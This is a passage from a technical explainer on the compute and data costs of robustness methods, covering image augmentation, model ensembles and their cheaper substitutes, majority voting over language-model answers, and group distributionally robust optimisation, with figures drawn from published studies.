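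When altering pictures slows training, engineers can add processors or move the work to the accelerator. They can also prepare altered pictures in advance, but that takes storage and reduces the pictures' variety. Mixup doesn't need any of these measures. Zhang and colleagues blend each batch with a shuffled copy of itself, so the program doesn't have to load a second batch.

### Gains that shrink on unfamiliar corruptions

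An augmentation can resemble a test corruption even when the two have different names. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) gives the example of motion blur. AugMix-style blending of shifted copies of a picture produces an effect very similar to motion blur, so a network can be trained on something close to blur even if nobody added blur to the training data.

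The team trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For each combination, they used an image network's internal features to measure how close the nearest altered pictures came to each corruption. This distance predicted the error well for most corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15. A few similar examples were enough to keep the error low. In one test, error on a type of noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

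They then built a new ImageNet test from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike the usual ones. An ordinary network had about the same error rate on both tests, but the networks trained with augmentation did not. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square of the picture, and DeepAugment alters the picture's representation inside another network.

| Augmentation | Error, usual corruptions | Error, dissimilar corruptions | Gain, usual | Gain, dissimilar |
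|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on the usual test, but on the new one Patch Gaussian lost nearly all its advantage while AugMix kept more than half. Five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new test isn't simply harder for strong networks. Training on varied alterations seems to help more with new corruptions than training on a single type, probably because a varied set is more likely to include something similar to them.

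Results also vary between laboratories. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) found that AugMix cut the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 30.5% to 15.2% but left it at 69.3% on corrupted ImageNet pictures. Two other teams had seen clear gains on ImageNet, so differences in training are the most likely cause of the discrepancy. A team that adopts AugMix may therefore not get the published improvement.

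Augmentation offers almost no protection against attackers. Yoo and Yoon tested five methods on ImageNet with an attack that limits the change to each pixel. Error ranged from 99.6% to 99.9%, compared with 99.7% after ordinary training. On natural shifts, the benefit depends on the data. In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) found a gain of 11 points on tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital and none on satellite pictures.

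### Pictures from a generator

A second neural network can make changes that no simple formula can, such as rendering a photograph in another style. It can also generate new pictures, like those in the two scaling studies of adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

The extra computation depends on how often the classifier reuses each generated picture. Diffusion generators start from random noise and remove it in many steps, each of which runs a large network. Suppose generating one picture takes 50 forward passes through a network the size of the classifier, and training on it once takes as much computation as 3. If the classifier sees the picture only once, generating it takes almost 17 times as much computation as training on it. If the team stores the picture and trains on it 90 times, generation adds only about 19% to the training computation.

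The amount of computation an augmentation method takes does not predict how much it helps. In Yoo and Yoon's tests, DeepAugment reduced error on corrupted ImageNet pictures by 12.7 points, the most of the five methods, but raised it by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10. StyleAug, which randomises a picture's style, raised ImageNet error by 6.2 points. Yoo and Yoon suggest that augmentation works when some of the altered pictures stay close to the originals. DeepAugment produced such pictures on ImageNet but hardly any on CIFAR, and StyleAug produced almost none on either. The results fit this explanation, but five methods are a small sample for a general rule.

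### Classes that lose

Data augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes. In a hypothetical test of ten classes with 100 pictures each, an augmentation might correct three mistakes in each of nine classes and add fifteen in the tenth. Average accuracy would rise by 1.2 percentage points, while accuracy on the tenth class would fall by 15 points.

According to *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023), Balestriero and colleagues reported in 2022 that ordinary crops and colour changes cause this sort of unevenness on ImageNet. The 2023 paper extends the question to methods like Mixup. One cause is that a change that is harmless for most classes can do serious damage to a few. A car with altered colours is still a car, but Hendrycks and colleagues show a colour change that can turn a bird into a different species, so that the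 network trains on a wrong label.

*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) compares the gap between the highest and lowest class accuracy with and without augmentation. It reports that its training method, which treats the task as a two-player game, limits how much augmentation widens that gap. Finding the problem is much easier than fixing it, because a team only has to break down its existing test results by class.

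Poorly chosen augmentation can also lower average accuracy. *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026) added 2,400 altered copies to 600 chest X-rays. Training accuracy barely changed, but test accuracy fell by 24.75% on average across the networks, and it fell further as the share of altered copies grew. The collection is too small to support a general warning about medical images, but a team with only a few hundred images would be wise to train once without augmentation and compare the results.

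### Augmenting text

Words can't change by small degrees as pixels can, so developers of language models change the format of training examples, paraphrase them, or have a model write new ones.

Changing the format is the closest text equivalent to flipping an image. A program can reorder the options in a multiple-choice question, turn a table into a list or add typing errors, all with almost no computation. Reordering the options can change which letter is correct, so the program also has to update the answer.

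A paraphrase takes more computation because a model has to write it. Generating a token takes about one forward pass, and training on it takes about as much computation as three. If the paraphrasing model is the same size as the model in training, generating a paraphrase that is used once adds about a third to the computation of training on it. A paraphrasing model ten times larger would use more than three times as much computation as the training. Paraphrases can also lose a "not" or soften an instruction, so a person or another model has to check that the old answer still fits. Fine-tuning sets are small enough to make this practical, but paraphrasing and checking the vast text used in pretraining would be a major expense.

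Synthetic text ranges from extra practice questions to complete attacks, and the attacks from OpenAI's GPT-Red are among the more expensive to produce. Examples at any price need variety for the same reason that altered pictures do. Howe and colleagues found this when they moved their meaningless text to the start of the prompt.

### Why the simplest kinds are everywhere

Flips and crops are so common in image classification that researchers count them as part of ordinary training. The "standard" networks in the AugMix experiments already used both, as did the baseline in the table of dissimilar corruptions. Flips and crops need no search, second network or extra passes. They also improve accuracy on unaltered pictures, which nearly every team already tracks.

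Some kinds of augmentation need a search before training or more computation during it. Cubuk and Zoph's team named AutoAugment's separate search as an obstacle to wide use, even though anyone could copy its policies for free. AugMix needs no search, but it triples the computation per pass and mainly helps on corrupted pictures. A team that never tests on corrupted pictures would see only a longer training run and a gain of about a point in clean accuracy, and might reasonably use the computation for a larger network instead.

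## What do ensembles cost, and when can the cost be avoided?

An ensemble of K separately trained models needs K training runs, K times the memory and K times the computation for each prediction, whereas data augmentation adds no computation at prediction time. The ensemble usually makes fewer mistakes than its members alone, and its confidence is more reliable when the inputs change. A single larger model can often match it, and several substitutes that need fewer resources keep part of the benefit.

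### Why averaging removes some mistakes

Suppose five classifiers choose between two labels by majority vote, and each is wrong on 10% of pictures. If their mistakes are independent, the vote fails only when at least three of them are wrong about the same picture:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If five classifiers are each wrong on 10% of pictures and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only 0.86%. If each is still wrong on 10%, but 8% of pictures fool all five and only their other mistakes are independent, the vote is wrong on 8.0%.

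Real networks behave more like the second group. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) combined five networks on ImageNet and lowered the error from 22.2% to 19.1%, removing about one mistake in seven. Distribution shift can add to the shared mistakes. For example, five networks trained only on road signs photographed on clear days may all fail in fog.

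Their method, the deep ensemble, averages the members' probabilities instead of counting votes. For squared error, the benefit follows an exact rule, which Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use to study what disagreement contributes:

ensemble's error = average error of the members − variance among the members

For example, one member gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Their squared errors, added over both labels, are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble gives the correct label a probability of 0.7, so its error is 0.18. The difference of 0.08 is the variance of the members' predictions. Identical members have no variance, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error.

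Members of a deep ensemble differ only because each starts from different random weights and is trained on the data in a different order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, as is common with other kinds of model, but this made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually benefit from having them all.

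### What K members cost

A WideResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million weights and uses 10.6 billion FLOPs per CIFAR-10 image. At four bytes per weight, one network takes up 146 megabytes. An ensemble of five takes up 730 megabytes and uses 53 billion FLOPs per image.

An ensemble's members don't depend on one another, so a team with enough processors can train and run them in parallel. This saves time but not computation, and it isn't always possible. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024) gives the example of a parts classifier in a sorting station, which has to keep up with the conveyor belt and may run on a mobile device.

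The first few members bring most of the gain. These are the ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues:

| Members | Error | Reduction from one member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | – |
| 2 | 20.5% | 1.7 points |
| 3 | 19.7% | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 19.1% | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 18.7% | 3.5 points |

Going from five members to ten doubles all the computation and lowers the error by only another 0.4 points. Engineering work is the only requirement that hardly grows, because the team reruns its existing training program.

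### Better confidence on corrupted pictures

The larger benefit may be in calibration. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on 80 corrupted versions of each picture collection (16 kinds of corruption at five strengths). Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy on the corrupted pictures. The table gives the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, and its "upper quartile" columns give the gap that a quarter of the corrupted versions exceeded.

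| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network's confidence using a single number chosen on held-out data, and takes almost no computation. On CIFAR-10 it achieves most of the ensemble's improvement at the median, but much less of it in the upper quartile. An ensemble is therefore most useful when the shift is severe. Ovadia and colleagues found that five members provided most of the benefit.

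The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of data. On advertising data with randomly altered entries, the ensemble's median calibration gap was 10.0%, compared with 9.7% for a single network. In another test, the researchers trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them with sequences from 60 unfamiliar classes mixed in. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of even their predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

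### Can one larger model do the same?

Abe and colleagues asked whether ensembles have any advantage over a single network that is equally good on ordinary test data. They compared ensembles of four networks with well over a hundred single networks on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet. A single network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures closely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones, and the ensembles followed the same trend. They were more accurate than their members on shifted pictures, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on ordinary pictures would predict. The same was true for squared error and for ensembles that mixed different network designs.

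In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single wider network both had a squared error of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

Ovadia and colleagues had concluded the opposite. They doubled the number of filters in each layer of a network and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption. But doubling the filters only multiplies a network's weights by about four, while their ensemble had ten times the weights of a single network. Unlike Abe and colleagues, they also didn't match the wider network and the ensemble on ordinary accuracy before comparing them. The later study by Abe and colleagues is therefore the better test, and it suggests that ensembles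 have no special kind of robustness.

A larger model that matches an ensemble doesn't necessarily need less computation. If it uses three times the computation of one ensemble member and matches an ensemble of five, the team saves 40% of the computation on every query. The ensemble is the better choice if the larger model needs eight times the computation. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single model to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. A team with a working model and no time to redesign it can still train four more copies and expect an improvement.

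### Cheaper substitutes

Each substitute below reduces a different part of the cost. The figures are multiples of what one ordinary model needs, and the memory column covers only the finished system.

| Method | Training | Memory | Computation per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | K | K | K |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | about 1.5 passes over the data | 1.1 | about 4, largely in parallel |
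| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | K |
| Distillation | more than K + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cascade | K | K | between 1 and K |
| Weight averaging | K fine-tuning runs | 1 | 1 |

**BatchEnsemble** stores one full set of weights and a small adjustment for each member. In Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, the weights of member i in one layer are

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

Here W is the shared table of weights, rᵢ and sᵢ are two short lists of numbers belonging to member i, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The product rᵢsᵢᵀ is a "rank-one" table, in which every row is a multiple of the same list. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds 1,024 numbers. For a ResNet-32, four members need 10% more weights than a single network, whereas an ordinary ensemble of four needs 300% more.

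The restriction lowers accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-100, the single network classified 78.3% of pictures correctly, BatchEnsemble 80.3% and the full ensemble 81.0%. BatchEnsemble kept about three-quarters of the gain, but it had 50% more training than the single network.

How much time BatchEnsemble saves at prediction depends on the hardware. Wen and colleagues report that four members ran three times faster than an ordinary ensemble because the processor handles four copies of each picture together. But each copy still goes through the whole network, and Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, consider this extra computation significant. An accelerator can absorb it if it has idle capacity; otherwise it will process fewer queries in the same time.

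Evidence on how well BatchEnsemble handles shifted data is mixed. Thuy and Benoit found that it matched a deep ensemble in accuracy and uncertainty on computer-generated pictures of 17 industrial parts. Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, found that BatchEnsemble raised the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly, from 26.5% to 27.0%, though it helped on unaltered ones. A team that wants robustness to corruption should test for it before relying on BatchEnsemble to save compute. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) also found, in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, that training an ensemble's members with Mixup can worsen the ensemble's calibration.

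Havasi and colleagues avoid the repeated passes by training several small networks inside one. During training, the network takes three different pictures at once and gives three answers. At prediction time, it takes three copies of the same picture at once, and the program averages the answers. This raises the computation of a WideResNet-28-10 only from 10.559 to 10.561 billion FLOPs. But the small networks share a fixed capacity, so each becomes less accurate as their number grows. In Thuy and Benoit's comparison, this method performed worse than BatchEnsemble.

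**Monte Carlo dropout** needs only one training run. Dropout normally switches off random parts of the network only during training. The Monte Carlo version also does this at prediction time, running the same picture through the network several times and averaging the results. Compared with an ensemble, it saves training and memory but not computation per query. Ovadia and colleagues used 128 runs per picture, though Wen, Tran and Ba found that eight did about as well.

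The runs in Monte Carlo dropout all use variants of the same weights, so they tend to share mistakes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. Monte Carlo dropout was still highly confident about some of the letters, while the deep ensemble was less confident.

**Distillation** trains one new network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities. For the imaginary classifier, training the five members takes 5 units and training the student takes 1. Labelling each picture once with all five members adds about 0.02 units, but labelling a newly altered version of each picture on each of 90 passes adds 1.7. The total is therefore between 6 and 8 units. At the higher query volume, training and serving together take between 106 and 108 units, compared with 505 for the ensemble.

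The student has only one network's capacity, and its output doesn't show how much the ensemble's members disagreed. If four members all give "cat" a probability of 50%, the picture is probably ambiguous. If two give "cat" 100% and two give "dog" 100%, the picture may be unlike anything in the training data. The average for "cat" is 50% in both cases, so a student trained on the average learns the same output for both. This loss may matter less than it seems, because Abe and colleagues found that disagreement added little to what the members' individual uncertainty already showed.

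**Cascades** run one member first and run the others only if its confidence is low. If 20% of pictures go on to the other four members, the average query takes 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 units of computation instead of 5. Cascades don't reduce training computation or memory, and the hardest pictures still take all 5 units. Some developers also use cascades of classifiers to guard language models.

The weakness of a cascade is that the first decision depends on a single network's confidence, which Ovadia and colleagues found to be poor under severe corruption. If the first member is confidently wrong, the others can't correct it because they never receive the picture. If a shift does lower the first member's confidence, more pictures go on to the others. When 60% go on, the average rises to 3.4 units, so the team needs spare capacity for those days.

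**Weight averaging** combines several models into one before use. The engineer fine-tunes one pretrained model several times with different settings, then averages each weight across the results, which produces a model the same size as the original. This seldom works with networks trained from different random starts, because they may store the same feature in different places, and averaging then mixes it with other features. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually have weights close enough to average.

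Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues popularised weight averaging in 2022 under the name "model soups". They found that the averaged model was often more accurate than the best single model in it, including on some pictures that differed naturally from the training data. Many teams already fine-tune several versions to find good settings and discard all but one, so for them averaging takes almost no extra computation. The method needs a pretrained model and, like distillation, produces a single model, so there are no separate predictions to check for disagreement.

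### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Netflix engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico wrote on the company's technology blog in 2012 that the winners of the first yearly prize had improved accuracy by 8.43% by combining 107 algorithms, after more than 2,000 hours of work.

Netflix put only the two best of the 107 algorithms into service. Blended together, they had an error of 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for the old system. That improvement of roughly 7.5% was most of the gain from all 107. Even these two needed more engineering, because the competitors had built them for 100 million ratings and Netflix had over 5 billion.

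The ensemble that won the $1 million Netflix Prize in 2009 blended hundreds of models, and Netflix never put it into service. The company tested some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. Its business was also moving from DVDs by mail to streaming, which made predicting star ratings less important. The engineers didn't give computing costs as the reason, so the case is weak evidence about those costs. It does show that the last models added to a large ensemble can be the hardest to justify.

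### Several answers from a language model

A language model can act as its own ensemble. Its answers vary because it picks each token partly at random, so a program can sample several answers to the same question and take the most common one. This needs no extra training or memory, but the computation increases with the number of answers.

The alternative to an ensemble is one answer from a larger model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 and $2 for the smaller GPT-5 mini. Input prices had the same ratio. Five answers from GPT-5 mini therefore cost the same as one from GPT-5, if all the answers were equally long.

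For its January 2025 report on the R1 model, DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, a form of distillation, and tested them on a 2024 mathematics competition. A model with 7 billion weights scored 55.5% with single answers and 83.3% when it took the most common of 64 answers. The second score was higher than the 72.6% that a model with 32 billion weights achieved with single answers, but it required about 14 times as much computation, assuming answers of equal length. The scores are rough because the competition has only 30 problems. The report gives no result for the smaller model taking the most common of four or five answers, which would have used about as much computation as a single answer from the larger model.

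Voting works best when answers are short and easy to compare, as in mathematics. It also requires the model to give the right answer more often than any one wrong answer. With two possible answers and five votes, a model that is right 60% of the time on a question improves to 68%, but one that is right 40% of the time falls to 32%. A malicious instruction in the prompt reaches all five attempts, so if it usually succeeds, voting makes the attack more reliable.

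## What does optimising for the worst case cost?

Worst-case optimisation adds very little computation. Its usual form lengthens training by less than 5%, and it produces a single model that runs as fast as before, unlike an ensemble. Most of the extra work is human, because someone has to define the groups, label the examples and tune the model on data from the rare groups. In the best-known experiments, average accuracy also falls by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Simpler methods do nearly as well on most tests.

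### The objective

Ordinary training assumes that the model will meet the same mix of inputs that it was trained on. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces this one mix with a set of plausible mixes, written 𝒬 and called the uncertainty set. It looks for the model that does best on the worst of them, using the same min-max form as adversarial training:

minimise over θ: the maximum over Q in 𝒬 of [ the average of L(θ, x, y) over examples from Q ]

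Everything depends on what 𝒬 contains. In group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted to large neural networks, 𝒬 contains every possible mixture of some groups chosen in advance. Suppose the road-sign classifier has an average loss of 0.2 on clear photographs and 1.2 on foggy ones. A mix with 30% fog has a loss of 0.5, and no mix can have a loss above 1.2, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest item. The objective therefore becomes

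minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of [ the average loss in group g ]

### One update with numbers

An earlier algorithm trained at each step on whichever group was worst at that moment, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Theirs gives each group g a weight q_g and changes the weights gradually:

1. Draw a batch of examples in which every group is equally likely to appear, and measure each group's average loss, ℓ_g.
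2. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η × ℓ_g), where η sets how fast the weights change.
3. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network, multiplying each group's loss by its weight.

With the losses above, equal starting weights and η = 0.1, the weight for clear photographs becomes 0.5 × exp(0.02) = 0.510, and the weight for fog becomes 0.5 × exp(0.12) = 0.564. Dividing both by their total, 1.074, gives weights of 0.475 and 0.525. The network is then trained to reduce the weighted loss, 0.475 × 0.2 + 0.525 × 1.2 = 0.725, and fog accounts for 87% of it. In ordinary training, fog would account for only 6% of the loss if 1% of the training photographs were foggy.

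If the losses never changed, fog would have over 99% of the weight after 50 updates. In practice the network improves on fog, so fog's weight stops rising.

Steps 2 and 3 take a few operations per group, while a single forward pass can take billions. Sagawa and colleagues found that running times differed by less than 5% for the same number of passes through the data. The imaginary classifier would need at most 1.05 training units, compared with 7.7 for training against a ten-step attack.

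### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on tasks with a misleading clue. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The network has to identify the type of bird, and the background indicates the right answer 95% of the time. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. (Some later papers swap the labels and call these 56 landbirds on water.) In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the network has to tell blond hair from dark, and the misleading clue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.

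Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. The team fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with these results:

| Data and settings | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
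| Waterbirds, one pass | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, usual settings | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, one pass | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues say it made none on Waterbirds either, but their figures show a gain of 17 points.

A large network can fit every training picture. Once its loss is near zero on all of them, it is near zero on the worst group too, so the reweighting has nothing left to correct. The network may have memorised the 56 waterbirds on land without learning what a waterbird looks like. Regularisation, meaning any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, prevents this. In the "strong penalty" rows, the penalty on large weights is 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one. In the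 "one pass" rows, training stops after a single pass through the data, instead of 50 passes for CelebA or 300 for Waterbirds.

A regularised network can't fit every training example. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training left the smallest group with only 35.7% accuracy, even on the training pictures. Group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy at 97.5%, and most of that carried over to the test pictures. Used alone, regularisation therefore harms the rare group, and group DRO may do nothing.

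Memorising still harms accuracy more in small groups. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group. On Waterbirds, the best value of C was 2, which adds 0.27 to the smallest group's loss and 0.03 to the largest group's. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

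With settings found by a wider search, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% under ordinary training to 91.4% on Waterbirds, and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA. It lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2.0 points on CelebA. In 10,000 CelebA photographs with the usual mix of people, total mistakes would rise from about 510 to 710, but mistakes on the roughly 85 blond men, very likely the worst group, would fall from about 44 to 9 or fewer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much similar error rates across groups matter in the application.

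### Labels, groups and tuning

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. CelebA came with gender labels, but most data sets have no label for the attribute that turns out to mislead the model. At five seconds per picture, one person would need about 226 hours to label a training set the size of CelebA's.

Engineers must also guess which attributes matter. Sagawa and colleagues tested a poor guess by replacing gender with "wearing lipstick" and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups instead of 4. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the right groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. But wearing lipstick is closely related to gender, so the test doesn't show what happens when engineers miss the misleading attribute altogether.

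Tuning may require the most extra computation. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each one five times, making 250 runs per data set. For group DRO, the five best combinations differed by less than two points, so a smaller search would probably be enough. But even ten runs of the imaginary classifier would take about ten training units, far more than the 5% overhead adds.

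Engineers also have to judge each run on its worst group, which requires examples outside the training set that are labelled with their group. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell by 14.9 points on average. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

This step is easier than usual on Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues gave the validation set equal numbers of each bird on land and water. A validation set with the same skew as the training data would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land. A single mistake would then change the measured accuracy for that group by seven points, and an engineer could easily pick the wrong settings by chance.

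### Too much caution

A developer who doesn't know the groups might choose a much wider uncertainty set, to protect against every way of reweighting the examples. This can ruin the model. Suppose 999 photographs each have a loss of 0.1 and one mislabelled photograph has a loss of 6, so the average loss is about 0.106. If 𝒬 allows any reweighting, the worst case puts all the weight on the mislabelled photograph, and training concentrates on fitting the wrong label.

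Limiting the weights helps. If no photograph can have more than ten times its normal weight, the worst case spreads over 100 photographs and has a loss of 0.159. The mislabelled photograph still accounts for 38% of that loss, up from 6% of the ordinary average. Weighting groups instead of single photographs gives better protection, because a bad label in a large group is averaged with many good ones. Very small groups lose this advantage, so dividing the data into smaller and smaller groups brings back the excessive caution.

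### Balancing the data

The simplest alternative is to train in the ordinary way on equal amounts of each group. Engineers can either discard examples until every group is the size of the smallest (subsampling) or draw from the small groups more often (equal sampling). Idrissi and colleagues compared both methods with group DRO on four data sets. In MultiNLI, the model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the misleading clue. In CivilComments, it must judge whether an online comment is toxic, and the misleading clue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

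| Training | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 39 |
| Equal sampling of classes | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 39 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 33 |
| Subsampling of groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 5 |
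| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 39 |

The three methods that use group labels show a statistically significant difference only on MultiNLI. Even ordinary training scored 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Much of the benefit first credited to group DRO can therefore come from a wide search for settings that suit the worst group.

Subsampling discards most of the training data, keeping 224 of the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA (about 3%). Each pass is therefore shorter, but the total amount of training also depends on the number of passes. On CelebA, the best subsampled model had trained on about 45,000 pictures, counting repeats, and the best group DRO model on 2.5 million. On Waterbirds, subsampling used more, at roughly 39,000 pictures compared with 29,000 for group DRO. Subsampling also depends less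 on careful regularisation. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling and 10.3 for group DRO.

On MultiNLI, group DRO beat the next best method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negative words are too weak a clue there to justify balancing, since few sentences contain them. Discarding over 90% of the data to remove a minor clue hurts the model more than it helps.

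Fixed weights may also fall short for a theoretical reason. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), some fixed weighting of the data gives the same model as DRO. But finding that weighting is as hard as solving the DRO problem. A deep network's loss isn't convex, so such a weighting may not exist.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned what the bird looks like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and found a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. The same network scored 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The earlier layers had evidently detected both bird and background, and the last layer, which combines these features into an answer,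 gave the background too much weight.

Their method keeps the trained network and replaces only that last layer. They run a small, group-balanced set of examples through the network, record the features, and fit a new last layer to them. They have only one setting to tune. For the imaginary classifier, recording the features of all 1.28 million training pictures would take one forward pass per picture, or about 0.4% of a training unit. A balanced set is usually far smaller.

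The method's worst-group accuracy was 1.5 points higher than the published result for group DRO on Waterbirds and 0.2 higher on CivilComments, but 0.6 lower on CelebA and 3.0 lower on MultiNLI. It needs group labels only for the validation set, which a team would have to label anyway for tuning.

The Waterbirds comparison somewhat favours last-layer retraining, which fits the new layer to validation pictures that group DRO used only to choose settings. The validation set was balanced by hand, so it should contain roughly 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. A team with a skewed validation set would have far fewer rare examples.

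The last layer can't use features that the network never learned. On the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C, Kirichenko and colleagues raised accuracy only from 39.8% to 40.7% by retraining the last layer on a mix of ordinary and restyled pictures. Training the whole network on the same mix gave 45.7%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They found that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to misleading clues.

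### Choosing text for language models

Developers have also used group DRO to decide how much of each kind of text a language model should train on. The groups are sources such as Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, so the text is already labelled by group. The aim is to learn faster across all sources, so developers use the method more to save computation than to defend against shift.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, trained three models:

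1. A small reference model, with 280 million weights, learns from the usual mix of text.
2. A second model of the same size, the proxy, trains with group DRO over the sources. The team discards this model and keeps only the group weights, averaged over the run.
3. The full model, with 8 billion weights, trains in the ordinary way on text drawn in those proportions.

The proxy's group weights depend on excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss, with negative values counted as zero. Weighting by raw loss would favour text that no model can predict. If both models have a loss of 2.3 on a page of random digits, the excess is zero and the page gets no extra weight. If the reference has a loss of 2.0 on a textbook page and the proxy has 2.6, the excess is 0.6 and the proxy still has something to learn from the page.

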